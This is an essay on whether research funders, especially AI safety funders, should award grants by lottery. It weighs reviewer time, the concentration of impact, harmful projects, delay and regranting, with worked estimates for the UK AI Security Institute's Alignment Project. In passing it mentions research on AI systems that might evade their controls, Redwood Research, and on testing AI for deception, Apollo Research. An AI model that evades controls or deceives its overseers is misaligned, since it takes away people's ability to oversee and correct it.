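Among Freiraum's applicants, 49.6% preferred the lottery and 47.8% a conventional round. Large majorities liked the reduced workload, but only 35% thought the lottery was fairer and 25% expected it to fund better projects. Applicants seem willing to give up some fairness and quality to save time.

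A lottery can also affect how applicants take rejection. In Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the head of the British Academy reports greater acceptance among those who were turned down. But a lottery can make some people hesitate to apply. *Sceptics and champions*, by Davies and Ingram, describes a small trial at the University of Leeds in which six proposals entered a draw for one grant. Three of the 12 applicants who gave their views said the draw had put them off.

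Lotteries have reduced the work of applying less than supporters hoped. In New Zealand, 75% of respondents spent as long on their proposals as they would have without a draw, and only 16% spent less. Liu and colleagues suggest that the promised saving "may have been over-stated", because applicants still had to convince a panel before entering the draw. They also cite an Australian study in which shorter forms did not reduce the time people spent applying, perhaps because most of that time goes into working out the idea. Few Austrian applicants changed their approach either, but only 60% of the winners and 48% of the others knew about the lottery when they applied.

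The savings are clearer when people reapply. Among Austrian applicants who lost the draw and resubmitted, 41% made no changes to their proposal or only superficial ones. They had good reason to, since losing a draw gives applicants no information about what was wrong with their proposal.

### Rare successes in small samples

None of these programmes was large enough to show whether a draw selects more or fewer of the rare projects that matter most. If one funded project in 100 is a breakthrough, the chance that *n* projects include none is 0.99ⁿ.

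| Programme | Sample | Chance of no breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's trial | 88 | 41% |
| 1000 Ideas | 107 | 34% |
| Experiment! | 183 | 16% |

Even these figures are too optimistic, because a comparison needs enough breakthroughs in each of two groups. In New Zealand's trial, only the winners received grants. If they made up half of the 88, the chance that none of them produced a breakthrough would be 64%.

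Suppose 2% of the Volkswagen jury's picks became breakthroughs, compared with 1% of the drawn projects. With 70 projects in each group, the drawn group would still have at least as many breakthroughs as the jury's group 46% of the time. A funder that saw equal results might conclude that its jury added nothing, even though the jury had doubled the chance that a project became a breakthrough. The foundation would have been just as likely to miss the opposite problem, a jury that rejected half of the potential breakthroughs.

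Comparing averages doesn't solve the problem. In the lognormal model with a *σ* of 2, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 70 is about 1.2 times the average value of a project. The foundation needed to detect a difference of about a quarter of that average. Citations usually vary less than project value does in this model, but they also understate how much the best projects are worth.

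Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2024), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding*, worked out what a proper trial would require. In their example, a British health research programme randomly assigns each fundable proposal to a lottery or to the usual committee, then compares how much the funded projects from each group benefit patients. This would measure how much better the committee's selection does than a lottery, which New Zealand's trial could not do.

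The trial would need 132 funded projects in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. That would take 1,320 applications if one in five succeeds. A funder that could enter 180 applications a year would need 7.3 years to make the awards. Stafford and colleagues allow another ten years for the research to reach patients, so the results would arrive about 17 years after the start. Running the trial might cost only about £1 million, since the grant money would go to researchers anyway.

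The target of 0.4 standard deviations is reasonable if outcomes roughly follow a bell curve, but very large if they are heavy-tailed. When *σ* is 2, the standard deviation is more than seven times the average, so one procedure would have to produce almost four times as much value as the other to reach the target. Taking logarithms makes smaller differences easier to detect but gives much less weight to the largest successes.

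A trial could count breakthroughs instead. The number of funded projects it would need in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the breakthrough rates under the two procedures, and the numbers 1.96 and 1.28 correspond to the same standards of evidence that Stafford and colleagues used. To tell a rate of 2% from a rate of 1%, *n* is about 3,100, or 6,200 projects in total. The funder in their example would need about 170 years to award that many grants. The British Academy, at 244 awards a round, would need 25 rounds, and its grants of £10,000 may be too small to produce many breakthroughs.

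Stafford and colleagues list exceptional scientific advances among the outcomes a trial could measure, but warn that they are very rare and slow to appear. They recommend that funders run trials together and consider outcomes that are easier to measure. A call with 100 applications from teams of three, four reviews each and a 10% success rate would provide 300 applicants and 400 reviews to study, but only ten funded projects, so lotteries have produced much better evidence about who applies than about what the projects achieve.

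A funder can answer some questions without holding a lottery. In what Stafford and colleagues call a shadow experiment, the panel makes its awards as usual, and a computer simulates a draw from the same fundable proposals. The funder can then see how a lottery would have changed the mix of fields or institutions, without affecting any applicant. But a shadow experiment can't show how people would respond to a real lottery, which was the main effect at the British Academy. It also can't show what the rejected proposals would have achieved with a grant.

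## Whether a few AI safety projects dominate impact

Nobody has measured how much each AI safety project has reduced the risk from advanced AI. The belief that a few projects produce most of the benefit therefore rests on indirect evidence, such as citations, reviews of past grants, surveys and funders' accounts of their successes. Only citations allow even a rough estimate of the top few per cent's share.

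### Citations

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, from a research group at Georgetown University, reports that AI safety articles have an average of 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. The average doesn't measure how concentrated citations are. It would be 33 if every safety article had 33 citations, or if one in 100 had 3,300 and the rest had none.

Two neighbouring fields have better figures. *Whose fairness?* (2026) covers 692 papers on bias in AI, with a median of 9 citations and a mean of 93.5. In a lognormal distribution with spread *σ*, the mean divided by the median is exp(*σ*²/2), so these numbers imply a *σ* of about 2.2. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) covers scientific papers that use AI. The top 20% receive about 80% of the citations and the top half about 95%, and a lognormal distribution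 with a *σ* of 1.7 fits both figures.

| Papers | Estimated *σ* | Share of citations held by the top 1% | Share held by the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On bias in AI | 2.2 | 44% | 70% |
| Science that uses AI | 1.7 | 26% | 52% |

The shares are estimates from the lognormal curve, not counts. They lie on either side of the 37% that the top 1% held in the earlier examples with a *σ* of 2. Some of the inequality among the bias papers arises because older papers have had longer to collect citations.

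In AI safety, the top papers' share of citations depends on which papers count as safety research. The *TAI safety bibliographic database* (TAI stands for transformative AI) tried to list all the formal research that safety organisations produced from 2016 to 2020, about 360 items. One reader pointed out that it included a 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks but left out another from the same year with four times as many citations, which would have topped that year's list by a wide margin. The compilers considered such papers borderline because researchers might have written them without any concern about advanced AI. A few decisions like this could greatly change that share. The compilers also warn that citations show at best how much people discuss a paper, which is a poor guide to its importance.

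*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a newer collection of almost 4,000 papers. Its compiler, a newcomer to the field, thinks that most of them are not substantive and that academics write them mainly to build a reputation. Even if this one person's judgement is right, the value could still be spread across more than a thousand useful papers.

### Early grants, two years later

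The best retrospective review of AI safety grants is small. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched online for the results of 23 grants that the fund had made about two years earlier, most of them related to AI. Sempere left out another five because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
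| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Between 11 and 17 of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected, depending on how the six that left few traces went. Some of those six may have done well, because when Sempere followed up on such cases, he found that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

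These categories can't show whether a few grants dominated, because Sempere judged each grant by its own aims. If ten of the 11 known successes were worth 1 each, the other was worth 100, and the remaining grants were worth nothing, a single grant would account for 91% of the value, but the table would look the same.

In the review, grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better, which hints that success was partly foreseeable. But experienced people also tend to have a larger online presence, which makes their successes easier to find.

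Sempere judged the grant for Robert Miles's AI safety videos more successful than expected. Miles received $39,000 when his videos averaged about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. A grantmaker could see that Miles already had an audience, but according to *Our grantmaking process*, other funders were sceptical of explaining technical work to the public at all. Some of the videos would probably have appeared without the grant, because Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters. Sempere could count the views but not how many viewers became researchers or donors, which matters more.

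The Long-Term Future Fund's scores can't show whether a few projects dominate impact. The fund explains that its managers mostly try to judge whether a grant clears the bar, and score less carefully when the answer is obvious. A grant they expected to be worth fifty times the minimum might therefore score only slightly higher than one they expected to be worth five times the minimum.

### What brought people into the field

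Surveys measure influence on people more directly. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, mainly from AI, or seemed likely to. Each listed the four most important influences on their career. University groups came first, with 82 mentions, followed by 80,000 Hours with 66.

The 25 most common entries received 426 mentions in total. The top entry had 19% of these and the top two had 35%, so influence on careers looks less concentrated than citations. The true concentration could be lower, because the top entry, "University groups", combines many separate groups. It could also be higher, because the list leaves out rarely mentioned influences, which makes influence look more evenly spread than it is. The survey also gives every career the same weight, though a programme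 that inspired one exceptional researcher may have done more good than one that inspired 20 others.

Only six people in the survey mentioned MATS, the research fellowship that Coefficient Giving now presents as one of its great successes, compared with 14 mentions of the philosopher Peter Singer's writing. MATS had existed for less than two years by the start of 2023, so few people could have named it. But a funder that ranked programmes by this survey would have put MATS near the bottom.

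### The successes that funders cite

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists nine examples of successful grantmaking. Besides MATS, they include Cybench, a test of AI systems' hacking abilities, and Redwood Research, which develops ways to stay safe even if an AI system tries to evade its controls. The funder has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015. Some seem to have gone very well, but nobody can calculate what share of the total impact came from these nine examples without values for them and for the other grants.

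MATS is the best documented example. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave $195,000 for the first programme under the MATS name. It gave another $1,008,127 for the second cohort, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*. By then the organisers had run one cohort, and the mentors included researchers from Anthropic and DeepMind. The funder therefore only had to judge each time whether the next step was worth funding, without foreseeing at the start that MATS would become a major route into the field.

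Reviewers of the first MATS proposal could have judged the original team, but not some of the people who contributed to the programme's later success. Ryan Kidd, now one of its two leaders, had not yet applied. Kidd later took part in the pilot and sent an organiser a document on how to improve the programme, and the organisers invited Kidd to join them.

It is less clear whether MATS would have succeeded without Open Philanthropy's money. The ARM Fund also supported the second round, so a refusal from one funder might not have stopped it. The first grant was probably harder to replace. MATS now accepts 4–7% of applicants, and many of those it accepts might have found another way into AI safety. So although over 80% of alumni work in the field, that figure overstates how many careers the programme changed.

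80,000 Hours also names two 2025 publications among the field's most influential grant-supported work. One is a graph from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It plots the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. The other is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI surpasses human abilities within a few years.

A grantmaker who knew METR's earlier work could have expected it to produce useful measurements, but could hardly have expected one graph to become a standard reference for how fast AI is improving. *AI 2027*'s large readership was easier to predict because the blogger Scott Alexander was one of its writers, but its effect on policy was not, since that also depended on what AI companies released around the same time. These are judgements made in hindsight. 80,000 Hours doesn't describe what the funders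 of either project expected, so neither example shows that a grantmaker recognised a hit in advance.

It is also unclear how much any one funder contributed. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Alexander says the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports organisations like METR and MATS, and another reader notes that Coefficient Giving has funded almost all of Alexander's examples. If either funder would have paid for a whole project, the other's grant made little difference to that project, although it freed money for something else. If METR had never drawn its graph, another group might have produced a different measure that was almost as useful.

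In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel says that the technical team roughly tripled its grants in a year and that he thinks the overall distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same. If so, the funder had not run out of excellent projects. But most of those grants were too recent to have shown results, so Mendel was describing the impact his team expected.

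### How similar projects end far apart

Success can be much more unequal than merit, because people read what others are reading and researchers cite papers that are already well known. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect.

A simple model shows how much early support can matter. Two equally good projects start with one supporter each. Newcomers arrive one at a time, and each joins one of the projects with a probability equal to its current share of supporters. In the long run, the first project's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. One of the two projects ends up with more than three-quarters of the supporters half the time, and with more than 90% a fifth of the time. If a grant gives one project a second supporter at the start, that project finishes ahead 75% of the time.

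Money can build up in the same way. Coefficient Giving recently renewed its support for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave over the previous four. Epoch may well deserve it, but its future output will partly reflect the larger budget, and a rival that narrowly missed its first grant would have no chance to build up funding like this.

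Careers can also depend on small events. One person in Bergal's post met someone at a retreat who offered him a job teaching at a machine-learning course. He expected to stay three days but stayed six weeks. The job led to an internship, where he got to know the person who later hired him.

Cumulative advantage can make a successful project look more valuable than it is. If two similar forecasts compete for the same readers and one gets 90% of them, it looks nine times as influential as the other. But if it hadn't been published, most of its readers might have read the other forecast instead, and the world would have lost only the difference in quality between the two.

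The study of physicists by Sinatra and colleagues points the other way, because it found lasting differences between scientists. In their model, the number of citations that a paper receives is

*c* = *Qp*

where *Q* is a factor that stays the same throughout a scientist's career and *p* is luck, which varies from paper to paper in the same way for everyone. Someone with twice the *Q* can expect twice the citations from each paper.

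Suppose that *Q* accounts for a fifth of the variation in the logarithm of AI safety projects' value, and luck for the rest. Reviewers who knew every applicant's *Q* but nothing about luck would have a predictive validity *ρ* of 0.45. If their estimates of *Q* had a correlation of only 0.6 with its true value, on the same logarithmic scale, *ρ* would fall to 0.27. This is still close to the level at which ranking doubled the value of grants in the most unequal case. Reviewers' rankings can therefore be useful even when luck accounts for most of the variation in outcomes.

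If small early accidents cause most of the inequality, a draw among similar proposals loses little, because no reviewer could have predicted which would do best. But if lasting differences between people cause much of it, a draw with equal odds ignores information that a funder can often get easily from track records.

A scientist's *Q* may partly reflect a famous university or an early success that made later papers easier to notice. Citations alone can't fully separate these advantages from the value of the work. A reviewer can use the advantages to predict who will be cited, but they don't always mean that the person's work is more valuable.

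### Harmful projects

The lognormal model assumes that every project has positive value, but AI safety projects can also do harm, and a few may do a great deal. Citation counts don't measure this harm. A safety paper that gave developers a faster way to build dangerous systems would probably collect many citations and look like a success. Sempere's lowest category was "not successful", so a harmful grant would have looked the same as one that merely failed.

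The most disputed example is Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which became one of the companies leading the race to build more powerful AI. But OpenAI had much richer backers and might have grown just as fast without the grant, so the grant's effect is as uncertain as that of the successes. People can even disagree about whether a result is good. A MATS graduate who joins an AI company's safety team counts as a success for the programme, but someone who thinks such teams mainly make a reckless company look responsible would count this as a harm.

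Damage to the field's credibility is easier to recognise, and some grantmakers already regret grants that caused it. Projects can also crowd out better ones by taking scarce staff. Bergal thinks many of the people research and policy organisations now hire could do more good by starting or shaping training programmes. If she is right, a grant for another research post can keep someone from more useful work, even when the research is sound. This is her personal judgement, and she works on the team that funds training.

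A few very harmful projects can greatly reduce the value of a draw. Suppose that in a pool of 100 projects, 98 are worth 1 each, one is worth 100 and one is worth −100. The average is 0.98, but it would be 2 without the harmful project, and about 1.5 if reviewers had an even chance of catching that project before the draw. Catching the harmful project would therefore be worth as much as finding a breakthrough of the same size.

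Some warning signs are visible beforehand. The Long-Term Future Fund looks for deceitfulness, a tendency to take risky action without consulting others, and rumours of bad conduct. These signs concern the applicant more than the plan, so an anonymous review would miss most of them.

### Research, training, policy and new organisations

The spread of outcomes probably differs between kinds of grant, although nobody has measured this in AI safety. Citations suggest that research results are very unequal. A training programme combines the results of many people, which should make programmes more alike. With a *σ* of 2, the standard deviation of one person's later value is 7.3 times the average, but the standard deviation of the mean for 100 independent people is 0.73 times the average. Programmes would differ more if some were better for all their participants. In Bergal's experience, programmes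 and events can do a lot of good without being exceptional, but written and video content has to be exceptional to do the same. A draw between two competent training programmes may therefore risk less than a draw between two writers.

Policy work is closer to all or nothing. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the campaign that stopped a moratorium on state AI laws in the US. Many groups can join such a campaign, and any one of them may have been decisive or changed nothing. Policy grants probably also have a heavier negative tail than most research grants, because a clumsy campaign can turn politicians against the whole field.

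New organisations may vary the most, since they can fail within a year or grow for a decade. Small grants to individuals sometimes lead to new organisations. Marius Hobbhahn began safety research in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, joined MATS the next year and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The fund can't take all the credit, because Hobbhahn had already studied machine learning for years to work on AI safety. But first grants like this are small, and the funder can see how the work goes before it pays for expansion. A lottery for first grants would therefore risk little money, but using one for renewals would mean ignoring what the funder had learned from the first grants.

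## What a lottery would save or lose in an AI safety round

A draw saves reviewers' time, so its value to an AI safety funder depends on how scarce that time is. At the largest funders it seems to be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers routinely say that staff capacity limits how much they give, according to 80,000 Hours, which has heard the same from other major funders. According to its *Grantmaking* page, FAR.AI had $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give away, but it takes only nominated applicants because its staff capacity is also limited. No AI safety funder seems to have tried a lottery to ease the shortage.

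### How scarce grantmakers are

Muehlhauser estimates in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would direct over $30 million in their first year, and plausibly over $100 million. If the funder hires one person fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. Muehlhauser was recruiting when he gave these figures, and some readers doubted there was a shortage. Marcus Abramovitch put the field at about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 full-time grantmakers, or only 28 workers per grantmaker, and many of those workers are at companies or governments that don't need grants. One of Muehlhauser's colleagues replied that this ratio isn't very informative, because much of a grantmaker's job is to bring new people into the field.

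A lottery could free the hours that grantmakers now spend choosing among applications. But Muehlhauser expects most of his team's new staff time to go into strategy and searching for founders, so a lottery would relieve only part of the shortage of staff time.

Those hours may soon become scarcer. 80,000 Hours guesses that donors had given under $5 billion to AI safety in total by mid-2026. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37–100 billion a year to all causes once both companies are public. But a crash in the value of the leading AI companies would make money the scarce resource again. Chen asks how likely these companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One commenter was given an AI model's answer of 10% and would have guessed higher. A funder should therefore work out what a lottery saves in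 both money and hours.

### The Alignment Project's first round

The best-documented round is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs with a coalition of governments, companies and charities. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first sent a form with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget, along with their five most relevant pieces of past work. Staff checked eligibility and background, then judged each form on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver.

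AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 42 countries and 101 were shortlisted. Each shortlisted team had four weeks to improve its plan and budget with a research sponsor from the funder's side. Expert reviewers and a board then assessed the full proposals and chose 60. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that over £27 million was awarded in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, so the average was about £450,000.

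In February 2026 AISI promised that the next round would open in the summer. By August applications were closed, and AISI thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The 41 teams rejected at the last stage therefore had no second round to enter. Teams that lost a draw would have been in the same position, so a rule letting them re-enter would have been worth little. AISI could still have helped them by telling other funders which proposals had passed.

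### Reviewing the last 101 proposals

Suppose that AISI had skipped the final review and drawn its 60 winners by lot from the 101 proposals. AISI has not published its costs, so the estimate below of what it would have saved and lost relies on assumptions. I assume that each full review takes 20 hours across all reviewers and that an hour costs £100. I also assume that, among the 101 proposals, scores have a predictive validity *ρ* of 0.2 and value is lognormal with a spread *σ* of 1.5.

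The review then costs about £202,000, or £3,400 per award. This is 1.3% of the £15 million the project launched with, and 0.7% of the £27 million it eventually awarded. By the selection formula used earlier, the 60 best-scoring proposals are worth 19% more on average than 60 drawn at random. On £27 million, that gain is equivalent to an extra £5 million of average grants, about 25 times what the review costs, so the review is clearly better than a draw.

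If each grant were £20,000 and the numbers of proposals and awards stayed the same, the 60 grants would cost £1.2 million and the review would add £202,000, or 17%. A funder that drew lots could spend that £202,000 on ten more grants. The 60 grants chosen by ranking are worth 71 average ones, so 70 random grants would be worth about as much.

The two procedures break even at about £18,000 per grant. If *ρ* is 0.1, the break-even point rises to £35,000, and if *ρ* is 0.3, it falls to about £12,500. The smallest Alignment Project grant is well above all three figures. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants are closer to these figures, since the 263 it made in the year to March 2023 averaged $34,600.

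A funder could also save on review by making it shorter. Suppose a two-hour check of each proposal has a *ρ* of 0.1, half that of the full review. The table shows how much value each procedure adds over a random draw, after subtracting its cost.

| Procedure | Cost | Net gain with £450,000 grants | Net gain with £20,000 grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Ranking after a two-hour check | £20,000 | £2.6 million | £95,000 |
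| Ranking after a 20-hour review | £202,000 | £4.8 million | £21,000 |

For small grants, the quick ranking beats both the draw and the full review.

The first cut was probably the best value for money. If two people spent 15 minutes each on 800 short forms, that took 400 hours and cost £40,000. Even with a *ρ* of 0.1, keeping the best 101 of 800 would raise the average value of those kept by 27%. That is more than the final review adds, and the first cut cost a fifth as much. Most of this advantage comes from rejecting seven applications in eight, whereas the final panel had to fund three in five.

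The draw saves more if it comes before the four weeks of work with sponsors. Suppose that each team put 60 hours into its full proposal and each sponsor put in ten. Drawing the 60 winners from the short forms would have spared 41 teams and their sponsors about 2,900 hours. At £100 an hour, adding this time to the cost of the review raises the break-even grant to about £44,000, still just below AISI's minimum. The winners could still have worked with sponsors after the draw.

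### Reviewers' hours as the scarce resource

An outside expert may charge £100 an hour, but a grantmaker's hour can be worth far more to a funder with unspent money. A grantmaker who gives out $30 million over 1,800 working hours a year allocates nearly $17,000 an hour, or about £12,800 if a pound is worth $1.30. Spending an hour on reviewing proposals instead only delays that money, so the hour's cost to the funder is however much less the money is worth after the delay.

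If a safety project loses half its value for every two years of delay, it loses 29% in one year, and a grantmaker's hour is worth about £3,800. The next table shows how much an hour of review adds, for comparison.

| Review | Total hours | Value added per hour, £450,000 grants | Value added per hour, £20,000 grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour check | 202 | £12,800 | £570 |
| 20-hour review | 2,020 | £2,500 | £110 |

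With large grants, the quick check is still easily worth a grantmaker's time, but the full review no longer is. With grants of £20,000, neither is worth it and a draw is better, unless a year's wait reduces a project's value by less than about 4%, in which case the quick check is worth doing.

So a lottery for small grants makes sense at a funder whose grantmakers are the bottleneck. The estimate of £3,800 is probably too high, though, because $30 million a year is an average that includes easy renewals of large grants, and an extra hour would move less money than an average one. The funder may also be able to hire part-time outside reviewers. One reader of Muehlhauser's post pointed out that other fields avoid such bottlenecks this way, and asked how far funders in this community do so. If outsiders can do the ranking at £100 an hour, the earlier table applies and the lottery loses its advantage.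 But the same reader noted that it is difficult to find AI specialists who are independent of the applicants.

Many funders already spend less time on small grants. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical research started with a 300-word expression of interest. The funder expected to decide on small grants after a fuller written plan and a short video call, and to discuss larger ones further. Funders may also be getting faster. Hazell wrote in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety grantmakers were investigating less rigorously than a year before.

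### Delay

The Alignment Project's deadline was 10 September 2025. AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week later, receive full proposals on 15 October and tell applicants the outcome between 5 and 19 November. According to the government's statement, reproduced by the grants directory Granted AI, the public announcement came on 20 February 2026, more than five months after the deadline. Some winners may have heard privately before then.

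A draw would have removed only some of this time, because background checks and contracts take time under any procedure. The final review was meant to take three to five weeks. If projects lose half their value every two years, a five-week delay reduces their value by about 3%, far less than the 19% that ranking adds. The review would have to delay the grants by nearly six months to cancel that gain. A lottery held once a year would also make most applicants wait longer than they would with a funder that decides as applications arrive.

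Applicants differ widely in how long they can wait, which the average doesn't show. A university professor can often wait five months, but someone deciding between a grant and a job offer may not be able to wait two weeks. 80,000 Hours describes a grantmaker who first looks for the quickest reason to reject an application, so that weak applicants hear back quickly and he can concentrate on strong ones. A grantmaker like this can also move an urgent case to the front of the queue, which isn't possible in a lottery drawn on a fixed date.

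### What screening must still catch

All these comparisons assume that the 101 proposals are safe to fund. Suppose that two of them would each do as much harm as ten average projects do good. A draw would fund 1.2 of the two on average, and the harm would cancel out the good done by 12 average projects, slightly more than the whole gain from ranking. If the 20-hour review includes the calls to former colleagues that would expose those two, a funder that replaces the review with a lottery still has to make those calls. The Long-Term Future Fund refuses projects it believes are harmful on balance, however much money it has, and a draw doesn't make that judgement easier.

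Some warning signs are hard for a single funder to see. In a discussion with Young (*What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, 2026), Austin Chen suggests an "AI safety court" to settle allegations about people in the field. Young would like a body to which people can report problems, but worries that it might discourage people from speaking or acting freely. A lottery would benefit from such a shared check more than ordinary review would, because nobody looks closely at the winners before the draw.

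Proposals that other funders have turned down pose a different problem, which 80,000 Hours calls adverse selection. Suppose that half of 100 proposals are good, and that a well-informed funder takes 40 of the good ones and 10 of the bad. Only 10 of the remaining 50 are good, so a second funder that draws lots among them will pick a good project one time in five, compared with one in two from the original pool. The remaining proposals may all read equally well, because the first funder often rejected them for problems the applicants didn't mention.

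The remedy is to ask why a project still lacks money. Muehlhauser says he knows of specific information against some organisations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round, and a reader replied that he should share it with that fund. But he also explains that good organisations can lack money because they are waiting in his team's queue or want to depend less on Coefficient Giving. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who gives out money through Manifund, considered why a fellowship for bloggers lacked money before he paid for most of it. He concluded that other funders had overlooked it rather than rejected it.

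AI-written applications could weaken the screening. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, looked at the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships for postdoctoral researchers. About 20% of proposals used to score below the 70% quality threshold, but only about 5% did in the latest round, after the rapid spread of language models. Bulla and Mikula argue that polished writing no longer reveals much about the science underneath, that funding decisions already resemble a lottery, and that funders should consider holding real lotteries.

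Better coaching or stronger applicants would also raise scores, so the timing doesn't prove that AI caused the change. If every proposal gains ten points, the order stays the same, so a general rise in scores doesn't make ranking useless. Ranking suffers only if AI helps weak proposals more than strong ones, or pushes so many towards the top of the scale that reviewers can't separate them. Both changes also damage a partial lottery, because the same scores decide which proposals enter the draw. If 95 of every 100 proposals pass where 80 did before, the pool includes 15 that would previously have been kept out, and each entrant's chance of being drawn falls by about a sixth.

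A lottery also favors people who submit many proposals. If each entry has a one in five chance, someone who uses AI to write five acceptable proposals has a 67% chance of winning at least once. Open Philanthropy invited researchers with several projects to send several expressions of interest. That is harmless when a grantmaker compares them, but in a lottery each additional one would be an extra ticket. A funder running a lottery would need to limit each team to one entry and check that the teams are real. It would also do well to rely on evidence that is harder to generate, such as past work, references and a short conversation. Using AI models to read the proposals isn't yet a safe solution, because they rarely matched safety researchers' preferences.

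### Other ways to stretch reviewers' time

The obvious alternative is to hire more grantmakers, which would do more than a lottery to create good projects because new staff can open up neglected areas. A colleague of Mendel's argues in *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that people underrate this benefit and assume extra grantmakers would only improve marginal choices. But hiring is slow. Muehlhauser's team extended its May deadline because too few people had applied, and it often hires fewer people than planned. The team can train recent graduates, but only as many as its senior staff have time to manage.

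Lightcone Commons instead pays independent evaluators 2% of the money that donors allocate through them, and keeps another 3% for itself. On a round of £27 million, the evaluators would receive £540,000, more than twice the assumed cost of AISI's final review. On 60 grants of £20,000 they would receive £24,000, which pays for a little over two hours on each of the 101 proposals at £100 an hour. The fee therefore encourages evaluators to review large grants thoroughly and small ones quickly, roughly in line with the worked example. It could also tempt them to recommend big grants that take little work to evaluate. Lightcone Commons shows donors the evaluators' past recommendations, which may limit this, but it takes years to tell whether a safety project was good.

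Regranting saves time by using knowledge that people already have. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total. The average grant is about $15,000, which in the worked example is too small to justify a 20-hour review, and regrantors often don't need one. Nanda already admired the work of Forethought, a research group, and asked it to apply before giving it $200,000. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, and credited much of his opinion to colleagues. In the 2025 cycle, eight projects received over half of the roughly $2 million that regrantors gave. A lottery with equal odds would have spread the money far more evenly, which is a loss if the regrantors' judgment was good.

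Regranting's weakness is that people know their friends best. One regrantor who gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind Lightcone Commons, disclosed that their employer was working with it. A lottery among screened applicants could reach people no regrantor has met. Young fears a return to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that year, let many individuals give away its money. Young asks which of those grants did the most harm, and the answer would also help funders design checks for lotteries.

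Funders can also make a small grant first and decide on a larger one after seeing results. Suppose the Alignment Project had given all 101 shortlisted teams £20,000 each, £2 million in total, and early results had raised *ρ* from 0.2 to 0.4. The remaining £25 million would fund about 55 full grants, worth as much as 77 average ones. The ordinary ranking would fund 60 grants, worth as much as 71 average ones. But the seed stage takes time, and if projects lose half their value every two years, a delay of about three months would cancel the advantage. Seed grants work best where a few weeks are enough to show whether an idea is promising. AISI already limits its risk in a similar way by normally paying monthly in arrears and requiring teams to report on milestones.

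A lottery fits the seed stage better than the later stage. *Journalism grants fund great work* (Cutts, 2026) proposes a seed-stage lottery for freelance reporters, who often have to do much of the reporting before they can apply for a grant to do it. One reporter spent 24 hours on an application for a grant that covered her expenses but not her time. Cutts would check only journalists' past work, not their proposed projects, and then draw lots for small grants to prepare full applications. The scheme is based on the rule that applying must not take more work than the grant is worth. In AI safety, a similar draw could pay new researchers to try out an idea for a month. But checking past work would shut out complete beginners, so the funder would need another test for them, such as a short exercise.

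Unlike partial lotteries, donor lotteries use chance to choose the person who decides, who then uses judgement to choose the project. Several donors pool their money, and a draw picks one of them to direct the whole pot, with odds in proportion to what each put in. Someone who contributes $5,000 to a pot of $100,000 has a 5% chance of directing all of it, so the expected amount they direct is still $5,000. Suppose a proper investigation takes 40 hours. Twenty donors with $5,000 each would need 800 hours between them, and few would bother. After a donor lottery, only the winner has to investigate, and $100,000 is enough to justify the 40 hours. This helps small donors who would otherwise guess or copy one another. A large foundation gains nothing from it, because it already has enough money to justify careful investigation and lacks only the people to do it.
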